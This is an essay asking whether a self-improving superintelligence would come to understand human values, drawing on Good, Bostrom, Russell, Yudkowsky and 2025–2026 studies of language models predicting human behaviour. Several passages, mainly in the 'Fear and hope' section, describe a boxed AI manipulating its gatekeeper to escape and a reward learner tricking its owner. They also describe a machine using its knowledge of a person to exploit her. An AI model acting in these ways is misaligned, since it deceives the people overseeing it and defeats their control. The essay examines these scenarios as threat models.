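# Would an intelligence explosion bring a better understanding of human values?

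## What an intelligence explosion is, and what understanding a value could mean

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines and quickly far surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. The expected result is superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every intellectual task. Many arguments about superintelligence assume that a rapidly self-improving mind would also get better at modelling human minds, and some also assume that it would learn what people value and why. Whether it would depends partly on how the loop works and partly on what "understanding a value" means, since the phrase can describe several quite different things a machine could do.

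### Good's argument

The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes Good's argument. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people can, and it could design one better than itself. That successor would be an even better designer and would build another machine in turn. Good concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind", and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

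He thought this followed "unquestionably", which is too strong. The steps show that each generation can improve on the one before, but not by how much. If every generation is ten per cent better at design than its parent, then after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as good as the first. But if the easy improvements come first and the gains halve each time, from ten per cent to five to two and a half and so on, the machines keep improving forever and never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion therefore also requires that returns on design skill do not shrink too fast. The claim that it would happen "quickly" requires another premise, since experiments and chip production take time. MIRI mentions doubters who have no specific objection but expect hidden obstacles to slow or halt progress, and shrinking returns would be one such obstacle.

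Another gap matters more for the subject of human values. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but the loop depends on only one, designing artificial intelligences. In MIRI's restatement, the machine that starts the explosion surpasses people at this task, which doesn't guarantee that its skill at understanding people would grow at the same rate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including social skills, so a machine without them wouldn't qualify. But a definition doesn't establish what the loop would produce, so the reasons for expecting a self-improving mind to model people better have to come from somewhere else.

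The word "intelligence" can also mislead. MIRI borrows a working definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg, who takes intelligence to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that this differs greatly from ordinary usage. People tend to associate intelligence with other good traits, such as honesty and reliability, so they expect a very intelligent machine to be decent as well. Legg's definition only requires the machine to be good at achieving its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm add that it need not have "understanding" in the sense of the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program could handle symbols correctly without grasping what they mean. If they are right, the definition of intelligence does not imply an understanding of human values, so showing that an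 intelligent machine would have one requires a separate argument.

### How far the loop has gone

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help more, would drive the explosion. The term covers very different degrees of automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of future AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes "full" recursive self-improvement as a fully automated process with no human oversight.

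Pachocki measures progress by log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A base model, trained only to predict text, gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in text held out of its training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 per cent. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes Good's loop in terms of this loss. Clever ideas lower it, a lower loss means a better model, and better models are better at coming up with clever ideas. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science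 officer Kaplan (2026), notes a large limitation of the measure, which is that it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

By late 2026 AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, though people still steer it. OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the company's figures and found the loss falling seven times as fast since February 2026 (about 0.156 a year) as before (0.022 a year). AI speeding up its own development might look like this, but OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Pachocki nevertheless thinks an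 avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant end-to-end speed-up of its AI research. According to the Russian news story *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI was writing more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed human editing. The company's index of 92 tests had risen only some 30 per cent faster since April, which was not statistically significant. At the end of November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he did not explain how,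 and that he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. After 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before (the range runs from 1.3 to 3 times), and that its own AI accounted for some 80 per cent of the speed-up. However, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* warns that the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure.

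Almost all of this concerns code, test scores and research tasks. OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, for example. Skill grows unevenly even within AI research. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring a training run and at 25 per cent of those that involve writing code to run finished models. A loop could go very fast on this kind of work, and it would still be unclear what the machines would learn about people.

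### Five things that understanding a value could mean

A woman tends a dead friend's garden because she promised to. She goes in all weather, though nobody would know if she stopped. Suppose a machine has watched her for a year and someone claims it now understands what she values. The claim could mean at least five things.

Understanding her value could mean correctly predicting what she will do, choose or say. If the machine forecasts that she will go on Thursday in the rain, we can check whether she does. Extending a pattern of weekly visits by another week is much easier than predicting what she would do if she moved to another town, or if the new owner of the house asked her to stay away. Even if a machine got all of these right, its forecasts might not include any statement of what she cares about.

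Value identification means working out which values lie behind a person's behaviour, as distinct from the person's habits, errors and biases. I. J. Good's successors and their critics can mean many things by "human values"; here the term means what people care about for its own sake, as distinct from what they happen to do or choose. The woman might garden because she likes it, because she wants the neighbours to think well of her, or out of a routine she has never examined. A machine that identifies her value would recognise that she is keeping a promise. Even that description is a little imprecise, because she may care about keeping her word in general or about keeping faith with this one friend, and those values could lead her to act differently if she had also made promises to people she disliked.

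A machine could name the promise correctly without being able to say why a promise should count. Understanding why, here, means being able to give the reasons people value something and apply those reasons correctly to new cases. The garden case is puzzling because the friend is dead and can no longer be disappointed. One answer is that the friend relied on the promise while she was alive, perhaps took comfort in it at the end, and was the only person who could have released the woman from it. Somebody might dispute that answer, but anyone who grasps it can say what would release the woman and what wouldn't. If the friend had said "until the house is sold", the sale would end the promise, but boredom wouldn't. If a hired gardener offers to take over, whether the woman can accept depends on whether she promised that the garden would be looked after or that she would look after it herself.

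Emergencies are a good test of this, because a merely memorised rule tends to fail in them. Muehlhauser and Helm mention a promise to meet someone for lunch. A duty-based moral theory might imply that the person who made it should not stop on the way to give life-saving help to a car crash victim, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. Muehlhauser and Helm use this case, and others against rival theories, to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify, and that after more than two thousand years of moral philosophy nobody has a set of principles free of such results. A neighbour's heart attack excuses the woman from Thursday's visit, but her promise still holds on Friday. Most adults see this at once, though few could write down the rule they are using. A machine could recite a rule about promises without understanding them, so how it handled the heart attack would be better evidence.

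Appreciation is harder to define. It means grasping those reasons as reasons, or seeing what is good about the thing valued. An anthropologist might learn the rules of a taboo well enough to rule on cases the elders have never met, and still see nothing in it. She can explain why they avoid the grove, but to her the explanation is only a fact about them. A machine might likewise give the right verdict about the sale, the hired gardener and the heart attack without seeing the promise as worth keeping, which appreciation would require. Checking its predictions against later events wouldn't test for that, and it isn't obvious what observation would, or whether appreciation requires feelings or a shared way of life. MIRI holds that an intelligence explosion doesn't require conscious machines, only machines that solve problems better than people do. If that is right and appreciation requires consciousness,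 an explosion could happen without any machine appreciating what people value.

Finally, caring about a value means giving it weight in one's own choices. Say the machine manages the property and could save money by paving over the flower beds. If it cares about the promise, it treats the promise as a reason not to pave, even when the woman is away and nobody is checking. Weight comes in degrees, so a machine that cared might still pave if the ground were about to collapse, just as the woman might miss a Thursday. A machine that didn't care might work out precisely what moves her and use that knowledge to sell her things for the garden. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is about caring in this sense.

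### The question

Which of the five does growth in intelligence bring, and does having one of them bring the next?

"Growth in intelligence" here means becoming better at achieving goals across many environments, as in Legg's definition, whether or not the growth is explosive. "Bring" means that the machine would end up with the achievement even if nobody had specifically tried to give it that achievement. Developers can train a machine to talk about promises, or try to make it keep them, but success would show only that a machine can have the achievement, not that the achievement comes with intelligence.

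The two halves of the question need separate answers. If each achievement brought the next, showing that growth in intelligence brings prediction would be enough to show that it also brings caring, the last of the five. If any one of them failed to bring the next, that inference would fail, though the later achievements might still come about in some other way. A mind also doesn't have to acquire the five in the order given here. A child of six can care a great deal about a promise, and be miserable at having broken it, years before she could say what would have released her from it.

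## Why a self-improving mind is expected to model people better

Of the five achievements, prediction is the one that people most readily expect growing intelligence to bring. Good's loop doesn't supply it on its own. Writers on superintelligence tend to take the rest of the argument for granted, but it needs four premises:

1. Self-improvement is general. A machine that becomes better at designing machines also becomes better at most other intellectual tasks.
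2. Predicting people helps with almost any goal, so an improving machine has a reason to get better at it.
3. Human behaviour has regularities that a machine can learn, and people have left plentiful records of it.
4. Human skill at reading people is far below the ceiling.

If all four hold, a self-improving machine should come to predict people much better than they predict one another. But a machine that improved only at mathematics might never learn to read facial expressions, and one that didn't need to understand people might not learn to, even if it could. If behaviour were mostly noise, there would be little to learn. And if a perceptive friend already predicts a person about as well as possible, even the most intelligent machine could only match the friend's accuracy.

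### Fear and hope on the same assumption

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists social manipulation among the abilities that would matter to a machine trying to take control of the world. It could help the machine escape human control, win support and steer what people do. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to that chapter, notes that Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization can do combined. Suppose the builders keep their machine cut off from the internet, and one employee decides whether to connect it. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes Bostrom's warning about such a gatekeeper, that "human beings are not secure systems". To get out, the machine has to predict how the gatekeeper will respond to different things it might say. It might find that mentioning his daughter's illness works without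 understanding why she matters to him.

As Muehlhauser and Helm point out, nobody can specify human values completely enough for a machine to follow them safely. Proponents of the hopeful plans therefore want a machine to work out the values, and they expect a smarter machine to do this better than its builders could write them down.

One such plan is value learning. *Superintelligence 21*, another entry in the reading guide, compares the machine to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't yet know what she needs. The machine assigns probabilities to several accounts of what is valuable, chooses the action with the highest average value weighted by those probabilities, and updates them as it learns. Suppose it manages the affairs of the woman who tends her dead friend's garden, and is considering hiring a gardener. It gives a 60 per cent probability that she only wants the garden kept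 up, which would make hiring worth 10, and a 40 per cent probability that she wants to tend it herself, which would make hiring worth minus 20. The average is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it doesn't hire. If she then says she would be glad of some help, and the 60 per cent rises to 90, the average becomes 7 and it does.

The guide contrasts a value learner with a machine that learns from rewards. If the owner keeps calling good actions "friendly", the reward learner may end up pursuing the word itself, and would trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what the owner values, so tricking the owner would make that evidence unreliable. To use the evidence, the machine must understand how people's words and actions depend on what they value.

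The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes basing safe machines on assistance games, which build in the same uncertainty. In these games, a person and a machine share one payoff, the satisfaction of the person's preferences, which only the person knows directly. The machine has to learn them from what she does and ask when it is unsure. It also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it has misread her. Russell worries that writing the preferences down instead would lead to the King Midas problem. The systems theorist Heylighen (2026) retells the story in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and left out that he also wanted to eat. In an assistance game, the machine also has to understand how a person acts on her preferences, including when she acts on them badly. If she snaps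 at it because she is tired, it shouldn't conclude that she has stopped wanting help.

The most demanding plan is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows where it is wouldn't help Fred by giving him box A, because he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity. The machine should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes would then agree. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that his real reason is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred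 faded. Yudkowsky would not count Fred's decision as the kind of wish the machine should act on.

To reach that verdict, a machine would have to know Fred's mind better than Fred does, using a readout of his brain or an approximate model of it. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary programming cannot do this, and wants to teach the task to a generally intelligent machine. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a short encyclopedia entry on the idea, describes the task as predicting what an idealized version of us would want. Unlike most predictions, this one cannot be checked against the outcome, because the idealized Fred never exists.

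The fear depends less on the four premises than the hope does. A manipulator only needs to predict what people will do. Value learning and assistance games also require identifying people's values, which even perfect predictions might not make possible. All three plans require the machine to act on what it finds, and knowledge alone might not ensure that it does.

### Would the improvement be general?

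A machine practising mathematics or programming can find out within seconds whether it has succeeded, because a proof checker accepts or rejects its proof and its code passes or fails the tests. It can therefore try millions of times and keep what works. No similar check exists for whether a friend's silence at dinner meant anger or tiredness. If self-improvement relies on automatic checks, it may produce a machine that is superb at mathematics but no better than before at understanding people.

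Heylighen similarly argues that extra computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, coding and chess, but that most decisions concern complex systems such as people, societies and markets, where further reasoning soon brings less and less. Agar points to a different unevenness in the history of AI, known as Moravec's paradox after the computer scientist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find hard have often been easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers beat the best chess players at a time when no robot could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a New Zealand city but couldn't have planned a trip there.

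Agar doesn't expect such gaps to last, and uneven skills at one moment are weak evidence about where a long process ends. One better reply, from Bostrom, is that a few narrow skills can produce the others. A machine that is very good at AI research could use that skill to build the social skills it lacks. This seems right, but the machine would still need something to train the new skills on, which brings back the question of checks.

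The other reply is that predictions about people can be checked automatically, at least where people write things down. When a base model guesses the next token, the guess can be checked immediately against the text. People wrote most of those texts, so each guess about how a sentence ends is a small forecast of human behaviour. But it takes years to learn whether a marriage will last, and what a person privately felt may never come out. Self-improvement should therefore help soonest with the parts of life where a record shows what happened next. Researchers can measure whether models have improved at predicting people.

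### How much use is predicting people?

The information scientist Benthall (2015) criticizes Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper* but accepts this premise. He writes that skill at prediction is valuable for a wide range of goals, and he treats social manipulation as partly a matter of predicting how people interact. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to deal with suppliers, customers, safety inspectors and whoever could turn it off, and it would do better if it could predict what they would do.

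Heylighen rejects a stronger claim, that intelligent machines with almost any goal would seek power and try to remove every obstacle. He points out that the obstacles to making paperclips include hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and that a machine trying to plan for all of them would never finish. But a machine can benefit from predicting some obstacles without planning for all of them, and it has more reason to predict what a person who can switch it off will do than what nesting birds will do.

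His account of relevance is a stronger objection. No mind can attend to everything, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The same would hold for a machine with limited time, and most goals require only a shallow knowledge of people. A baker, for example, needs to know how many loaves the town will buy on Saturday, but not which customers would give up a holiday to nurse a sister.

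A machine that could lock people out would also have less reason to predict what they would do, just as a farmer who shuts the gate no longer has to guess whether the cows will wander into the road. Predicting people would therefore be most useful to a machine that still depends on them, and it may depend on them for a long time. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a large gain in power. Bostrom likens a supercomputer's relation to us to that of a man to a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like that of an elephant to a mouse. A machine that was far cleverer than people but not far more powerful would have to keep predicting them.

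A machine pursuing almost any goal among people has some reason to predict them, but usually only in the respects that matter to that goal. Plans for machines to learn human values avoid this limit by defining the machine's goal, from the start, in terms of what people want.

### Regularities, records and noise

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016) makes the strongest case that a machine could learn to predict people from existing records. By then, simple statistical methods could already use people's Facebook "likes" to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends could. Few people would have guessed some of the patterns, such as that men who liked a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" were more likely to be heterosexual. The methods used little data and not much intelligence, and Sotala expects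 a more sophisticated system to learn more from the same records.

He also answers the objection that social skill takes years of dealing with people. Chess players improve mostly by studying old games. They cover the grandmaster's next move, guess it, and check whether they were right. A machine could do the same with forums, mailing lists and videos, hiding each reply and trying to predict it, and it could work through a vast number of conversations at once.

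Benthall doubts that greater intelligence alone can improve prediction very much. He models a predicting machine with Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D). The machine starts with a prior, P(H), which is the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies the prior by P(D|H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and divides by P(D), the overall probability of the evidence. The machine could predict better with more accurate calculation, faster calculation, a better prior or better data. Accuracy can improve only until the calculation is perfect, and hardware limits speed. Reasoning can't produce a better prior, because the prior is by definition set before the machine sees the evidence. The remaining option is better data, which the machine has to collect from the outside world.

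Suppose a machine has to forecast whether the woman will visit the garden in a week when the whole street is away. Say the probability that she goes is 90 per cent if she visits to keep her promise, and 20 per cent if she visits to impress the neighbours. The neighbours have been at home every week so far, so both hypotheses fit the record equally well, and no amount of calculation can tell them apart. If the machine starts at even odds, seeing her visit once while the street is empty would raise the probability of the promise hypothesis to about 82 per cent.

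Benthall concludes that shrinking returns could slow self-improvement enough to keep Good's loop from exploding. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If both rise in step with intelligence, as they might when good data become harder to find, growth is linear rather than exponential. Benthall doesn't regard this as decisive. The argument concerns how quickly a machine would improve and leaves open how good it would eventually become.

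The limits Benthall describes are real, but that doesn't show that machines are close to them. No engine can be more than 100 per cent efficient, but we can't tell from that alone whether today's engines could be twice as good. The limit on priors is also less strict in practice than in the model, because engineers constantly change the assumptions built into a learning system after seeing what works. In Bayesian terms they are still learning from data, but the data are about learning systems, and a self-improving machine can easily produce more. Data about people are harder to produce, although a huge stock already exists. Benthall's caution about that stock still applies, because a correct calculation can give worse forecasts when the sample is biased. For example, people post about their holidays more often than their quarrels, so a machine that learned about marriage from couples' posts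 would overestimate how happy marriages are.

Heylighen goes further, arguing that working on itself cannot give a mind a much broader or deeper understanding of the world outside the data it already holds. People who reflect can correct mistakes and see more deeply, but the gains shrink unless they test their ideas. Models have already been trained on most of what people have written, and much of what matters was never recorded. For example, crime figures may show roughly where and when burglaries are likely, but nobody records what each potential burglar feels from moment to moment.

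This is a good argument against a machine that has only its memory to work with. It is weaker against one that can ask questions, run surveys and watch what happens, though these take time, which is a problem if the explosion is over in days. A machine may also have more to learn from data it already holds. Heylighen grants that neural networks can find patterns in real-world data that people have missed, and the Facebook likes were available for anyone to analyse.

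Noise is a different problem because more records may not reduce it. Sotala quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up with every step into the future until more computing power doesn't help. In weather forecasting, small errors in the first measurements grow, and each extension of the forecast may require exponentially more measurements. Sotala thinks human societies may be similar. He also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on a study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

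Sotala replies that people may be able to forecast the consequences of an unforeseeable event quite well. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but afterwards a good forecaster could say something useful about whether the United States would threaten military action or whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden. A machine that knew how people usually react could do well at forecasting such consequences and still fail to predict the surprising events themselves.

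People also differ from the weather because they can react to forecasts about themselves. A contrary teenager who always does the opposite of what is predicted will order coffee if she is told she will order tea. Every forecast she hears will be wrong, however well the forecaster knows her, but the forecaster can still predict her order by writing down "coffee" and telling her "tea". With crowds, even a public forecast can come true. Suppose that some of a candidate's supporters stay at home when her victory looks safe, so that announcing a vote share of x per cent produces an actual share of 72 − 0.2x per cent. Announcing 72 per cent produces 57.6 per cent, but announcing 60 per cent produces exactly 60. A forecaster can therefore learn how people react to forecasts, just as it learns other regularities in their behaviour. This is easier for a manipulator, which can keep its forecasts secret,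 than for an assistant that is meant to explain itself. A woman who knows that a machine is studying her to learn what she values may start performing for it.

### How far below the ceiling are people?

Experience makes some professionals much better at their work but leaves others little better than beginners. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, livestock judges, chess masters and accountants perform well. The poor performers on the list include clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, parole officers and several other groups whose work is judging people.

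There are two possible explanations for this list. People may be so hard to predict that no one could do it well, in which case a machine would soon stop improving. Or the experts may be failing to learn because they seldom find out whether they were right. Sotala stresses the role of feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and learns the answer by the next, while a personnel selector never sees how rejected applicants would have done. If poor feedback is the problem, a machine with millions of case histories could overtake the experts, although it wouldn't know how the rejected applicants would have done either.

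The best evidence that human forecasters could do better comes from a tournament that Tetlock helped to run. The Brier score measures the error in a probability forecast, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The tournament's best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others, and 0.07 by the end of the second. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, but they broke questions into parts and weighed more considerations than other people do.

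A machine could simulate scenarios with many more factors than a person can. According to Klein's research, which Sotala cites, people running a scenario in their heads manage about three causes and six steps, while computer models handle thousands of variables. Even a few more factors could improve a forecast. One professor used three economic factors to forecast fairly well how Poland would move to a market economy, but he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive plants. A model that also included how people in government behave could have done better.

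Sotala also gives a general reason to expect that minds can be more capable than ours. The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of more intelligence ran out at just the level these allow. This is plainly right for chess, but it may be less true of reading people, since natural selection worked on that skill directly. Heylighen notes that humans, as social primates, evolved to infer one another's beliefs and desires quickly because it helped them cooperate and compete. That history may have brought us nearer to the limit of what is possible in reading a face than in playing chess. It can't have prepared us to judge a stranger from ten years of purchases, so a machine's advantage is likely to be largest in tasks like that. The Facebook study fits this picture, since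 the machine did better than people's friends, but only slightly.

### A ceiling on single choices

Chance can put a hard limit on prediction. Suppose a man chooses between soup and a sandwich every working day, and in identical situations takes the soup 70 per cent of the time, at random. A forecaster who says "soup" every day will be right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, and no forecaster can do better. One who says "soup" on a random fraction q of the days is right with a probability of 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1. Imitating the man, by setting q to 0.7, gives an accuracy of only 58 per cent. A machine that improves from 60 to 69 per cent has therefore made nine-tenths of the possible progress, and a successor could add at most one point, however intelligent it was.

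Giving probabilities doesn't remove this limit. The best forecast is a 70 per cent chance of soup every day, which earns an average Brier score of 0.42, not much better than the 0.5 for knowing nothing. The superforecasters could reach 0.07 only because their questions involved far less chance than this man's lunch. How much a machine can improve therefore depends heavily on what it is trying to predict. A small gain on a test of human choices may mean that the predictor is poor or that little improvement was possible.

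Predicting how many people in a canteen will choose soup is easier than predicting one man's lunch. If 10,000 people each choose soup with a probability of 70 per cent, independently of one another, the total will be within about 90 of 7,000 on 95 per cent of days. The cook can order the vegetables with confidence even though each person's choice is as uncertain as before. If people copy one another, the total will vary more, but a forecaster could learn about the copying. A manipulator can also work with averages, since someone who could raise the chance of a choice from 70 to 80 per cent among a million people would change about 100,000 choices without knowing which ones.

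"At random" may also mean only that the forecaster hasn't found the cause. Yudkowsky calls this kind of uncertainty about what a person will want "spread". Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because of quantum randomness, unknown facts, or a calculation too large to carry out. Only the quantum randomness would be unpredictable to every possible mind. More data could reveal the unknown facts, and more computing power might make some of the calculations feasible. Where the spread stays too large, Yudkowsky wants a young machine to stop guessing and call a programmer.

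Suppose the man takes soup on 90 per cent of cold days and 10 per cent of warm ones, and three-quarters of the days are cold. He still takes soup on 70 per cent of days over the year, but a forecaster who checks a thermometer each morning will be right 90 per cent of the time. A clever forecaster could discover the pattern without observing the man any further, by matching the dates on his old receipts with weather records.

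## Whether more capable models predict people better

Researchers have compared language models with hundreds of thousands of people who took part in surveys and experiments, which gives some evidence on whether more capable models predict people better. The answer depends largely on how a model became more capable. It may be newer, be larger (with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it), have had more post-training (which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner), or reason for longer before it answers. All of these have generally helped in mathematics and programming, but only some help in predicting people, and others can make predictions worse. None of the studies covers the strongest models of December 2026, and several stop at models from 2024 or 2025.

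### Forecasting averages

The sharpest improvement between two models was in forecasting the results of a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, with 119 human experts. They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts rise and fall in exact proportion to the results and 0 when the two have no such relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.07, GPT-4 scored 0.89, and the experts' pooled forecasts scored 0.87.

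Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a much broader test, published in *Nature* in July 2026 and described by the economist Steve Bickley. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, 119,330 people in all. In such an experiment, some participants might read a message about vaccination while others don't, and the effect of the message is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The collection contained 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as imaginary respondents, using profiles with details such as age, education and party, and calculated the effects from the simulated answers.

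The effects GPT-4 predicted correlated strongly with the real ones, and it did about as well as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the answers, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online when its training data ended.

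However, Bickley notes that GPT-4 estimated the effects at around twice their real size, an error that doesn't affect the correlation. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model forecasts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Someone who knew the error was steady could correct it by halving every forecast, but otherwise they would expect a campaign to achieve twice what it does. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, human forecasters also overestimate effects. GPT-4 was less accurate on a second collection of 15 very large studies, but so were the experts, which suggests that those results were harder to predict.

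Other models exaggerate too. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reran 156 psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a warning frightens only people who already worry. Their effects were consistently larger than the human ones. This may be partly because simulated people differ too little from one another. A standard effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread within them, so halving the spread doubles the effect size.

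People risk nothing by answering a survey, so a test in which they spent money is useful. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a contest to forecast which of 30 technology ventures would raise more on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All launched after the models' training data ended. The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual one, while 346 managers and three trained investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Adding the human forecasts to the model's made them worse, whereas in the *Nature* study the combination beat either alone. These results are compatible because averaging helps when two forecasters are about equally good and make different mistakes, and on Kickstarter the people were much worse than the model. But 30 ventures is a small sample.

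*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at predicting how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviour. The researchers combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to get 555 cases, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each of 555 American participants rated 50 cases from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), which gave about 40 ratings per case. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings. Among models the researchers tested a few months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 per cent. GPT-5 accounted for slightly more of the variation than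 GPT-4.5 (91 per cent) but beat fewer people, so the newer model was not clearly better.

GPT-4.5's remaining errors are odd. Participants gave waving to a friend in one's own room an average rating of 7.72, but GPT-4.5 predicted 3.02. It also predicted that Americans would disapprove of reading in church (2.73, against an actual 6.43), perhaps because it interpreted "reading" as reading a novel rather than a prayer book, and that they would be very relaxed about running in one's own room (8.03, against 5.15). The models tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging several models' predictions would not remove these errors.

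Beating every participant is also less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were giving their own opinions, not trying to guess the average. A woman who reads her Bible in church and rates doing so 9 misses the average by more than two and a half points, even if she knows that other people are stricter. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that people and model did different tasks, but argue that someone judging appropriateness is reporting their sense of a shared norm, and so is estimating what others think. This is partly right, since few people regard the rules about belching as a matter of personal taste. But a fair comparison would ask people to guess the average too, and some would surely come closer than their own ratings did.

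### Forecasting disagreement

If half of a town rates a proposal 0 and the other half rates it 9, a forecast of 4.5 matches the average but nobody's actual rating. A better test is to have the model predict how many people will give each answer.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built such a test from 20 datasets with participants in more than 130 countries. Suppose that 70 per cent of people would divert a runaway train so that it kills two people instead of five. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 100, and a forecast of 50 per cent, which treats the answers as equally likely, scores 0. In between, the score depends on how much of the distance from 50 to 70 the model has covered, so 62 per cent scores 60. Overconfidence can produce a negative score: a model that expects everyone to divert the train gets minus 50. (The benchmark uses the average distance over a whole dataset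 rather than the distance for each question, but the idea is the same.)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, scored 40.8. In the train example, that would mean forecasting about 58 or 82 per cent instead of 70. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Within a family, larger models generally did better, but the score rose with the logarithm of size, so going from ten billion parameters to a hundred billion would add about as many points as going from one billion to ten billion.

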